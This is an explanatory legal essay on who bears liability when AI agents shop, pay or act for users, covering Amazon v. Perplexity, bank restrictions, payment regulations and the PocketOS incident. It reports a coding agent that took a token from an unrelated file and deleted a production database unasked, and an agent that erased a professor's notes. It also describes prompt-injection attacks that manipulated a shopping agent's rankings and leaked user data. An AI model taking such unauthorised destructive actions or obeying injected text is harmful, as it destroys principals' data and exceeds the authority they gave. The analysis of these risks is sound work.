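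The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, vacated the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depended on the meaning of "accesses". The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it. The panel therefore had to decide who enters Amazon's system when the Assistant shops there.

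The judges took their technical description largely from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a toaster. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which link to open. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which then requests the next page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

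This left three candidates for the one who "accesses" Amazon: Perplexity, the Assistant and the user. The panel rejected Perplexity because its servers had not entered Amazon's system. It rejected the Assistant because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the user, who, in the panel's view, accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

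The second step proves less than it seems to. If the Assistant is a tool, its user could be Perplexity as well as the shopper. The statutory definition of "whoever" includes companies, which can use a tool to enter a computer just as individuals can. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant through a customer's account. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the panel as answering that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to gaining entry. The result therefore depends mainly on the path the data takes.

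The rule of lenity also gave the panel a reason to prefer the narrower reading. The same words define both a crime and a civil claim, so courts resolve real ambiguity in them in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, a shopper who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity break in. The judges doubted that Congress, which wrote the law to target hackers, wanted that.

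### An earlier case and the California claim

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together. Facebook users gave it their login details, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook even after Facebook had told it to stop. The court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their credentials. Amazon's case looked similar because users had consented, Amazon had explicitly refused access, and Perplexity had ignored its letter.

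The panel distinguished the 2016 Power Ventures opinion on two grounds. First, that opinion had mostly discussed authorisation and, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out, had assumed without much analysis that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers. Second, Power Ventures' own systems had caused the messages to appear on Facebook, without a user's machine in between. Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 lower-court decision that a browser extension had not accessed Meta's servers by collecting data already sent to users. That case did not fit well either, because the Assistant does more than collect data passively. The panel acknowledged that older technology offered no perfect comparison.

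The second distinction is more persuasive because the path of the messages is at least a factual difference between the cases. The first relies on the court having only assumed the point, but that assumption may still be right, and Facebook could hardly have won if Power Ventures had not accessed its computers.

California's computer crime law should have been easier for Amazon. It covers people who knowingly and without permission access a computer or cause someone else to access it, and it defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity's instructions lead to clicks, which lead to input. The panel accepted that this definition was broader than the federal one, but held that the question was still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again decided that it was the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*,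 welcomes the ruling but notes that the reasoning on both statutes was largely identical. Reusing the reasoning is a weakness because two parties can cause the same event. The shopper causes the purchase by asking for it, and Perplexity arguably causes each step by choosing it.

### Amazon's case for control

In August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of AI agents, and that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's fact-finding and followed precedent (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

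The argument about who can best prevent harm deserves more weight than its failure in court suggests. If a flaw in one company's assistant made thousands of customers buy the wrong thing on the same afternoon, Amazon might notice the pattern first, because it sees everyone's orders, and it would certainly have to handle the returns. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could stop that assistant without inconveniencing human customers. But a label in the user-agent string is only as reliable as the company that writes it. It can help a shop deal with a cooperative developer, but it can't protect the shop from one that leaves the label out.

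Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon reasonably replied that the Assistant does much more than that, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The panel did not settle the comparison. Amazon's description is better for a question about a wrong purchase, because Safari does not choose what to buy, but it is less useful for deciding who accessed a computer.

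The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It called a worse shopping experience an abstract injury and thought customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. It found the evidence of security risks limited. The judges added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

Giving website owners everything Amazon wanted would also create a problem for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented alongside McCarthy, accepts that server operators need a legal power to refuse access so they can fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. If every site could bring a hacking claim when software ignored its preferences, people would have to check each site's rules before letting software help them use it.

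### What the user gains and risks

The ruling helps shoppers who like the Assistant, because Amazon cannot use these two statutes to take it away as long as the facts remain as the panel understood them. It also frees Perplexity from one type of claim. But under the ruling, the shopper is the person who accessed Amazon, and Mike Masnick concluded in the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that the agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might." Goldman also asks whether Amazon could bring its hacking claims against users. It would be odd if the panel's reading exposed users to criminal liability, since the panel rejected Amazon's reading partly to protect them from it.

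Ordinary shopping probably carries little legal risk for customers. They have permission to enter their own accounts, and under *Van Buren* a person who may see certain information does not break the law by looking at it for a purpose the owner dislikes. The risk would be greater for a customer who sent the Assistant back in after Amazon had closed their account or personally told them to stay away.

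Suppose a prompt injection on a product page makes the Assistant open a part of Amazon's system that the customer has no right to enter. The federal claim against the customer should fail because they did not intend this. Perplexity could again argue that its servers never accessed Amazon's. Amazon would then bear the loss unless it found the attacker or succeeded with another kind of claim.

Users are more likely to face trouble under contract law. In a footnote, the court said its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service. Customers have accepted those terms, and if the terms forbid AI agents, a customer who uses one is in breach. Amazon seems more likely to close customers' accounts than to sue them, because suing individual shoppers would be expensive and unpopular.

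Developers could still face other claims, including interference with contracts and trespass to property, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that copied public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that such copying was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

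The ruling would also be of limited help to an airline that sold the unwanted $2,400 ticket. If the assistant ran in the traveller's browser, the airline could cite the Ninth Circuit to argue that the traveller, rather than the assistant, visited its website. But visiting a website is different from agreeing to a price, and the judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They expressly left tort claims open, so a traveller could still accuse the company behind the assistant of negligence. Because they were reviewing a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

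### Agents on the developer's servers

Many AI agents run in the cloud rather than on the user's computer. Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Huxiu's *爆火的Meta Muse 撞上亚马逊的“墙”* (2026), an article by the legal writer Zhang Ying, argues that this could change the legal answer because requests to Amazon come from Meta's machines and Meta's systems control the login sessions. A court could more easily find that Meta had entered Amazon's computers, and *Power Ventures* would then let Amazon override the customer's consent. Cooley also reads the decision as leaving room for liability where a company's servers contact the website directly or the company has more control over the agent.

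A user might tell such an agent on Monday to buy a toaster if the price falls below $30, then close the laptop. On Thursday night, while the user is asleep, the agent finds one for $29 and orders it. The two companies' servers communicate directly rather than through the user's browser. The user gave the instruction three days earlier, whereas the panel had stressed that Comet's Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The August reasoning would probably not protect this developer.

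The developer could still argue that the user is the one who acts, since an agent is not a person whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop, and the user chose the product and the price. Goldman points to *Cablevision*, where the customers of a remote video recording service counted as making the recordings because they had pressed the button, even though the company provided the recorder. That case was about copyright, but it shows that owning the machine does not always make a company the actor. Goldman's other example favours website owners. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. By his account, the brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG kept helping, for instance by passing their requests through its own internet addresses. He expects courts to look for the point at which a provider's help makes it the actor, a line he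 calls "currently invisible".

WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. A developer that follows this advice may escape a hacking claim, but the user then becomes the one who accessed the site. Someone buying a toaster may see no difference between this design and one with a direct connection, and the Assistant will not choose any better. The developer's liability for hacking can therefore depend on a technical choice that has little to do with whether the purchase goes wrong.

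Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, although Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Blocking an agent is quicker than suing, but it works only when Amazon recognises the agent.

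The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The panel had limited its holding to the record before it, so if Amazon proves that Comet works differently than that record describes, Perplexity may have to argue again about who accessed Amazon.

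## AI agents in bank accounts: when an unwanted payment counts as authorised

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated the shopper as the person who enters Amazon's website, even when software does the clicking. American banks now argue similarly about payments, saying that a customer who gives an AI agent a bank login is responsible for what the agent does with it. Whether banks can hold customers responsible depends largely on federal rules from the 1970s that were meant for lost cards and stolen codes.

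### The restrictions of October 2026

On October 13, 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside AI agent into its systems, because that was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the bank turns away third-party agents when it detects them using customers' login details. It still supports open banking providers, which pass account data from a bank to an app with the customer's permission. Meta's Muse reads its users' balances and transactions through one of these providers, Plaid.

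Dimon said that customers who let a third-party agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's executives said customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something unwanted.

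Other institutions set similar limits. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, though customers can authorise read-only access through approved providers. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposit accounts. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that the bank was working out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises, and that a human should approve any money leaving an account (Sunil, 2026, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*). The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as its clients. 财联社 reports that Schwab plans a controlled connection instead, which would let outside models look up balances and research but not transfer money.

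*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on October 22, gave the most alarming account. Unnamed sources said that major banks were finding outside agents inside customer accounts, generally because the customer had handed over the login. They said some agents had contacted call centres or tried to do things that seemed to go beyond their users' instructions. EconoTimes notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, denied having seen any rogue agents on its platforms. The article is good evidence that bankers are worried, but it gives no number of incidents or amount lost, and it is much weaker evidence that agents have disobeyed their users.

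Banks often cannot tell whether a user authorised an agent. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had got into the account some other way. Two industry leaders said at a conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

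Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products with higher yields. The average American checking account pays about 0.1% a year, while some online banks and investment platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average rate and at least $330 at the higher ones, and could easily tell an agent to look for a better rate. The chief executive of Wells Fargo considers the lenders' fear greatly exaggerated, since customers can already move their money online in minutes. Still, as with Amazon and its advertisements, a restriction that protects customers from bad agents may also protect the company's income from agents that serve customers well.

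Of the banks' two main measures, a read-only connection protects customers more reliably than blocking agents that log in with the customer's password. The read-only connection is a structural protection. If it accepts no command to transfer money, planted text cannot make an agent transfer any, unless the agent also holds the customer's password. Blocking is only probabilistic, because the bank has to recognise the agent first. Some banks allow agents to do a little more than read. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Customers had to approve each trade and could still approve a bad investment, but the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

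### Regulation E

If an agent makes an unwanted payment from an American consumer's bank account, the consumer's main protection is Regulation E. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards and most electronic transfers, but not credit cards or business accounts. It limits a consumer's losses from an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". A transfer meets that definition if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

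An assistant with a $600 limit has no actual authority, in the agency-law sense, to spend $2,400, so on this definition alone the traveller with the unwanted ticket would have a reasonable claim.

An exclusion probably defeats it. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means that the consumer can use to initiate transfers, and an online banking password would ordinarily count. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is fully liable for any transfers that exceed the authority given. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because the consumer chose that person and the bank cannot know what the two privately agreed.

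When a transfer does count as unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report the problem. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it bears at most $50, and one who reports later bears at most $500. No cap applies to transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier unauthorised transfer that the consumer still has not reported.

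These tiers are less harsh than they sound, because late reporting makes the consumer liable only for transfers that the bank can prove a prompt report would have stopped. The table applies the tiers to a case in which a thief steals a debit card and buys the $2,400 ticket.

| When the thief buys the ticket | When the cardholder reports the theft | Most the cardholder can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The day the cardholder notices the card is gone | The next business day | $50 |
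| The day the cardholder notices the card is gone | Six business days later | $50 |
| Five business days after the cardholder notices | The next business day | $500 |
| More than 60 days after a statement that showed the thief's first purchase | After the ticket purchase | $2,400, plus up to $500 for earlier purchases |

Carelessness does not change these figures. Under the commentary, even a consumer who wrote the PIN on the card keeps the same limits.

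### The $2,400 ticket, paid by debit card

The thief's case is fairly settled. The traveller loses the money first, and the bank must refund at least $2,350 if the traveller reports the theft promptly. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate and must provisionally credit the account if it needs longer. The bank may not bear the final loss either, because card network rules often let it recover the money from the merchant when a stolen card is used online. The airline may then go unpaid for the ticket.

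Suppose instead that there is no thief or planted text, and the assistant simply gets the task wrong. The bank will rely on the exclusion because the traveller gave the assistant the card details. The traveller could reply that the exclusion covers only a *person* to whom the consumer furnished the card, and that software is not a person. This argument is unlikely to help much. If the assistant is only a tool, the traveller initiated the transfer by using it, and the first condition of the definition fails. If the company behind the assistant initiated the transfer, the exclusion applies, because the company is a person and the traveller gave it the card. The law firm Gamma Law, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), notes that software cannot itself be held responsible for a payment. Under Regulation E, the traveller is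 probably the responsible party as far as the bank is concerned. How a court would reach that result is unsettled, but the traveller would most likely bear the full $2,400 unless the deployer or the airline gives some of it back.

The case of planted text is much harder to predict. The traveller's lawyer would compare the stranger who wrote the text to a hacker who takes over a customer's computer and makes it send a payment. The hacker initiates that transfer, and the customer never gave the hacker a card or a password. The bank's lawyer would compare the assistant to a nephew who uses the traveller's card to buy the wrong ticket because a swindler persuaded him to. The nephew initiates that payment with a card the traveller gave him, and the swindler never has the card.

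Both comparisons are plausible, and the better one may depend on how much of the payment the planted text determined. Text that fixes the payee, the amount and the moment of payment works much like malicious code. A false claim that a certain fare is the best available is closer to ordinary deception, since the assistant still weighs it against other information. The ticket also complicates the traveller's claim, because the money went to a real airline, which issued a real ticket in the traveller's name. A bank could call that ticket a benefit, even if the traveller cannot use it. The traveller would have a considerably better claim if the money had gone to the stranger's account.

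If a dispute over whether a transfer was authorised goes to court, the Act helps the customer by requiring the bank to prove that it was. A bank that cannot tell whether an agent was following instructions may have trouble proving this, and would also have trouble exposing a customer who regrets a purchase and falsely blames the agent. Banks therefore have reasonable grounds to keep agents out until they have better records.

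In both versions that involve the assistant, the traveller should call the bank at once to say that the assistant's transfers are no longer authorised. The exclusion then stops applying to later transfers. A traveller who notices the bad ticket on Tuesday but doesn't tell the bank may also have to pay for the hotel the assistant books on Wednesday.

Regulation E might also apply to the deployer. It places duties on a company that issues a consumer a card or other access device for an account the company does not hold, if it has no agreement about the device with the bank that does. An assistant that stores a user's bank login and pays on command looks somewhat similar, but it is unclear whether a court would say that the deployer had "issued" anything. The traveller would still have to overcome the exclusion.

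### Terms that make the agent's acts the customer's own

In November, several banks put their position into their online terms. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that under Citi's new terms, anything an outside agent does after the customer gives it access counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms, and Wells Fargo's were due to take effect on November 24. According to Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, the banks are telling customers that they are on their own if an agent "gets hacked or makes a mistake".

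If an agent merely makes a mistake, the terms add little, because the exclusion in Regulation E probably leaves the customer liable already. But suppose a criminal steals thousands of bank logins from the company that runs an agent and empties the accounts. The criminal initiated those transfers, and no customer furnished anything to the criminal. Customers probably keep their protection even though they shared their passwords with the company. A bank could argue that sharing the password started the chain of events, but customers who write a PIN on their card do not lose their protection either. The commentary provides that no agreement between a bank and a consumer can impose more liability for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, so terms that make customers liable for such a theft are likely to be unenforceable.

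The terms could still affect the outcome. Prompt injection falls in the disputed area between the two cases, and a customer who reads that the agent's acts count as their own may not make a claim they could have won. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on December 8 that California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted these losses to customers.

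### Credit cards, and the rules in Europe

An American traveller who pays by credit card is in a better position, but would probably still owe the $2,400 if the assistant simply made a mistake. Regulation Z, the corresponding federal rule for credit, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the cap does not rise if the cardholder reports the use late. The cardholder also has not parted with any money yet and can generally withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. But use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the commentary again makes cardholders liable when someone to whom they gave the card exceeds their instructions.

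Regulation Z is somewhat more favourable to the cardholder than the debit card rule when planted text tricks an assistant into making a purchase. Its commentary counts a transaction as unauthorised if a person obtained the card, or *otherwise initiated the transaction*, through fraud. A stranger who never saw the card but tricked the assistant into using it fits this wording better than the debit card rule's, though it is uncertain whether the stranger or the assistant "initiated" the purchase.

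Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that they did, and a record that the card was used is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though it may deduct up to £35 if the card was lost or stolen (€50 in the EU directive from which these rules come). The cap does not protect customers who fail, intentionally or through gross negligence, to keep their security details safe. A bank could argue that typing a password into an unapproved agent is such a failure and, unlike an American bank, could then leave the customer with the whole loss.

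The European system gives customers stronger protection before a payment is made. EU rules generally require customers to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, and the confirmation must relate to the specific amount and payee. The traveller would see a request to approve $2,400 and could refuse. Exemptions include some small payments and some later charges that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement. For payments that go through the merchant, customers can also claim a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help a traveller whose only consent was a general instruction to the assistant. But the refund right does not apply if the assistant's click on the $2,400 fare counts as the traveller's consent,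 because that consent was for an exact amount.

### Replacing the bare card number

The banks object more to agents holding a customer's password or card number than to agents making payments. In mid-November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that JPMorgan was blocking agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. By December 7, JPMorgan was in talks with technology companies about building its cards into their agents, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026).

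Giving an agent an ordinary card number is risky, because whoever has the number can try to spend up to the card's full limit at almost any shop. PYMNTS describes Stripe, a payments company, using virtual cards that work only once for agents' purchases, though merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard instead wants agents to pay with tokens, which are numbers that stand in for the customer's chosen card, so that customers keep their rewards.

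If the issuer also caps spending on the virtual card or token, it works like the prepaid card in the first section. The cap limits the size of a loss but not the number of losses. In the earlier example of a deployer with a million bookings and one failure in a thousand, a cap of $600 per booking would still leave about 1,000 bad tickets, but their total cost would be at most $600,000 instead of $2.4 million.

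### Signed mandates

A virtual card with a cap shows how much an agent could spend, but not what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, is meant to record both. It relies on *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital statements. The user's phone or computer signs a mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key signed the text and that the text hasn't changed since.

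In the first version of the protocol, when the user is present for the purchase, the assistant finds a flight and the airline's system produces a "cart" that lists the exact ticket, the price and any refund conditions. The airline signs the cart, which commits it to that offer. The user then looks at the cart on a trusted screen and signs it too, typically with a fingerprint or a similar check, which creates a *cart mandate*. A separate *payment mandate* goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It shows that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present, so they can consider this when deciding whether to approve the charge.

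Often the user will not be present at the time of purchase, for example when the agent has to wait for a refundable fare to fall below $600. In that case the user signs an *intent mandate* in advance. It contains the agent's own plain-language description of the request and conditions such as which merchants are acceptable, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the permission expires. The agent can then buy without asking again, but a merchant that doubts whether an offer fits the request can require the user to confirm it.

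Everyone keeps a copy of the signed statements, which would improve the evidence in most of the disputes described above. A traveller who signed a cart for a non-refundable $2,400 ticket will struggle to deny consent, while one who signed only a mandate for a refundable ticket under $600 can prove that the purchase fell outside it. The second traveller might also have a new answer to the exclusion in Regulation E, because handing over a card furnishes the means to spend anything up to its limit, whereas a $600 mandate arguably furnishes no means of spending $2,400. This argument is not yet safe to rely on, because the regulation was written long before such mandates existed and a court might look only at whether the customer gave the agent access at all.

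### What a signature and a cap guarantee

As long as the secret key stays secret, a valid signature on a cart guarantees that the amount, payee and stated terms were signed with the user's key, and that neither the agent nor the merchant altered them afterwards. This protection against forgery and tampering is structural. A spending cap also guarantees a limit on total spending, under the same assumptions as the prepaid card.

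An intent mandate can guarantee less, because it must be compared with the purchase. A program can check conditions in fixed fields and get the same answer every time. If the mandate requires a refundable fare and the airline's signed cart describes the fare as non-refundable, the program rejects the purchase. This would stop the $590 non-refundable ticket that a $600 prepaid card would let through. But if a condition such as "not too early in the morning" appears only in the ordinary-language description, a model has to interpret it, and the protection is probabilistic again.

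Neither tool can show that the purchase was a good idea. A refundable ticket for $580 can satisfy every condition in the mandate and still be for the wrong airport, or cost $200 more than the same seat on another website. A signature also doesn't prove that the user understood what they signed. The agent writes the description in an intent mandate, and a user in a hurry may approve one that leaves out the word "refundable". The signature can then make the user worse off, because it gives the bank and the airline proof of consent to a purchase the user never meant to allow.

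*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) demonstrates the weakness in a security test. The researchers built a shopping agent on the protocol with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and attacked it with prompt injection. One attack manipulated how the agent ranked products, and another made it give away sensitive user data. Both used ordinary written prompts and did not need to break the cryptography. The test involved a single agent on a 2025 model, so it cannot show how often a current commercial assistant would fail. But a better model would not fix the flaw in the design, because the mandates protect the user's decision only after the agent has influenced it. If a traveller sees one manipulated recommendation, finds the price acceptable and signs, they have authorised the payment under every rule discussed here and will probably have to seek compensation from the deployer.

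## The deleted PocketOS database: when an AI agent harms the customer it works for

Federal law gives American bank customers some protection against unwanted payments, but a company whose AI agent destroys its data has no comparable protection. It depends largely on the terms it accepted from the agent's maker and the firm that stores the data. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

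### Nine seconds

PocketOS ran Cursor, a coding agent from the company Anysphere, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.

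To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, PocketOS lost the live database its customers relied on and the backups attached to the same volume.

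On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had a record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had also asked the agent why it deleted the volume. It replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model asked to explain itself composes an answer after the event. Even the reasoning that a model writes while it works may not reflect how it operates, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article.

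The reply is more useful as a record of the agent's instructions. It quoted a rule that prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and the agent did not use it to delete the volume. A sensible programmer would see that a rule against overwriting code applies even more strongly to erasing a company's database, but the wording left the model to infer this.

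An apology from software also doesn't compensate the customer. In a similar case, a Claude agent that was asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. It then blamed "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### How the data came back

Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out.

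Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer got all its data back. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, so Crane may have had more to restore from than he could see.

Other customers could not count on the same recovery. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a Railway volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard. Railway therefore knew that API deletions had no recovery period before the agent deleted PocketOS's database.

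A later customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the disaster backups that had saved PocketOS in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or switched on backups. Crane's post, by contrast, had 6.8 million views within days, which may have helped him get the chief executive's attention.

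Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed every action, and an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

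Because the data was recovered, the lasting loss was probably much smaller than it looked on Saturday. PocketOS and the rental businesses still lost days of work, and they bear that loss unless one of the suppliers compensates them.

### What a human contractor would have owed

If a human contractor had deleted the database, PocketOS would have had someone to sue. A human agent owes the principal obedience, loyalty and care. Under the Restatement, as Kolt sets it out, agents must act with the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances. They must also tell the principal about important facts, including their own breaches. A contractor who used a password from an unrelated file to erase a disk, without checking what was on it, would almost certainly have broken the duties of obedience and care.

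Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. This describes the technical failure well, but agency law distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is authorized to do. A bookkeeper who knows the combination of the safe has no authority to empty it. Similarly, a token in a file enabled the Cursor agent to delete the volume, but Crane had not given it permission to do so.

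This distinction would help PocketOS in a claim against the agent if the agent could be held liable. It helps less against Railway, whose system received a valid token and treated the request like any other. Railway could argue that PocketOS was responsible for whoever used its token, like a bank customer who hands over a password.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists PocketOS both as the company that deployed the system and as one of the parties harmed. It lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers. A court would also have to consider PocketOS's own part in the loss, because PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup with another provider. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew how powerful the token was, and Abdelwahab's admission about the confusing process supports him.

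PocketOS could sue any of the three suppliers for negligence, but the claim would be difficult, so the contracts matter a great deal. Courts disagree about whether deleted data is damaged property or pure economic loss. Railway's quick repair of its API would also be of limited help to PocketOS, because American federal courts generally do not allow later repairs as proof of negligence, although the German court in the Aesthetify case relied on the company's later fixes.

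### What the vendors' terms provide

Terms of service for AI products usually leave most of the risk with the customer. In June 2025, Cursor changed its terms to warn that AI suggestions might contain errors and to make users bear all the risks of using them (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). This is reasonable when a programmer reads a suggestion before accepting it, but less so when an agent acts without showing one. PocketOS, for example, never saw a suggestion to delete the volume. Anysphere could reply that a customer who lets an agent run commands has accepted its suggestions in advance.

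A newer version of the terms took effect on January 13, 2026, and was in force when the agent deleted the database. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, this version made fees non-refundable and put all liability on users who submitted payment card or financial account data. A company that runs a coding agent near its payment systems could easily submit such data without noticing. Cursor also tells customers at the start of its *Terms of Service* to read the section that limits its liability.

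Beta features carry the most risk for the customer. In an earlier copy of its *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for business customers, Cursor accepts "no liability whatsoever" for beta services and says they are not meant for production use. A company that gave a beta agent access to its live database under those terms would probably have no contractual claim against Cursor for any damage.

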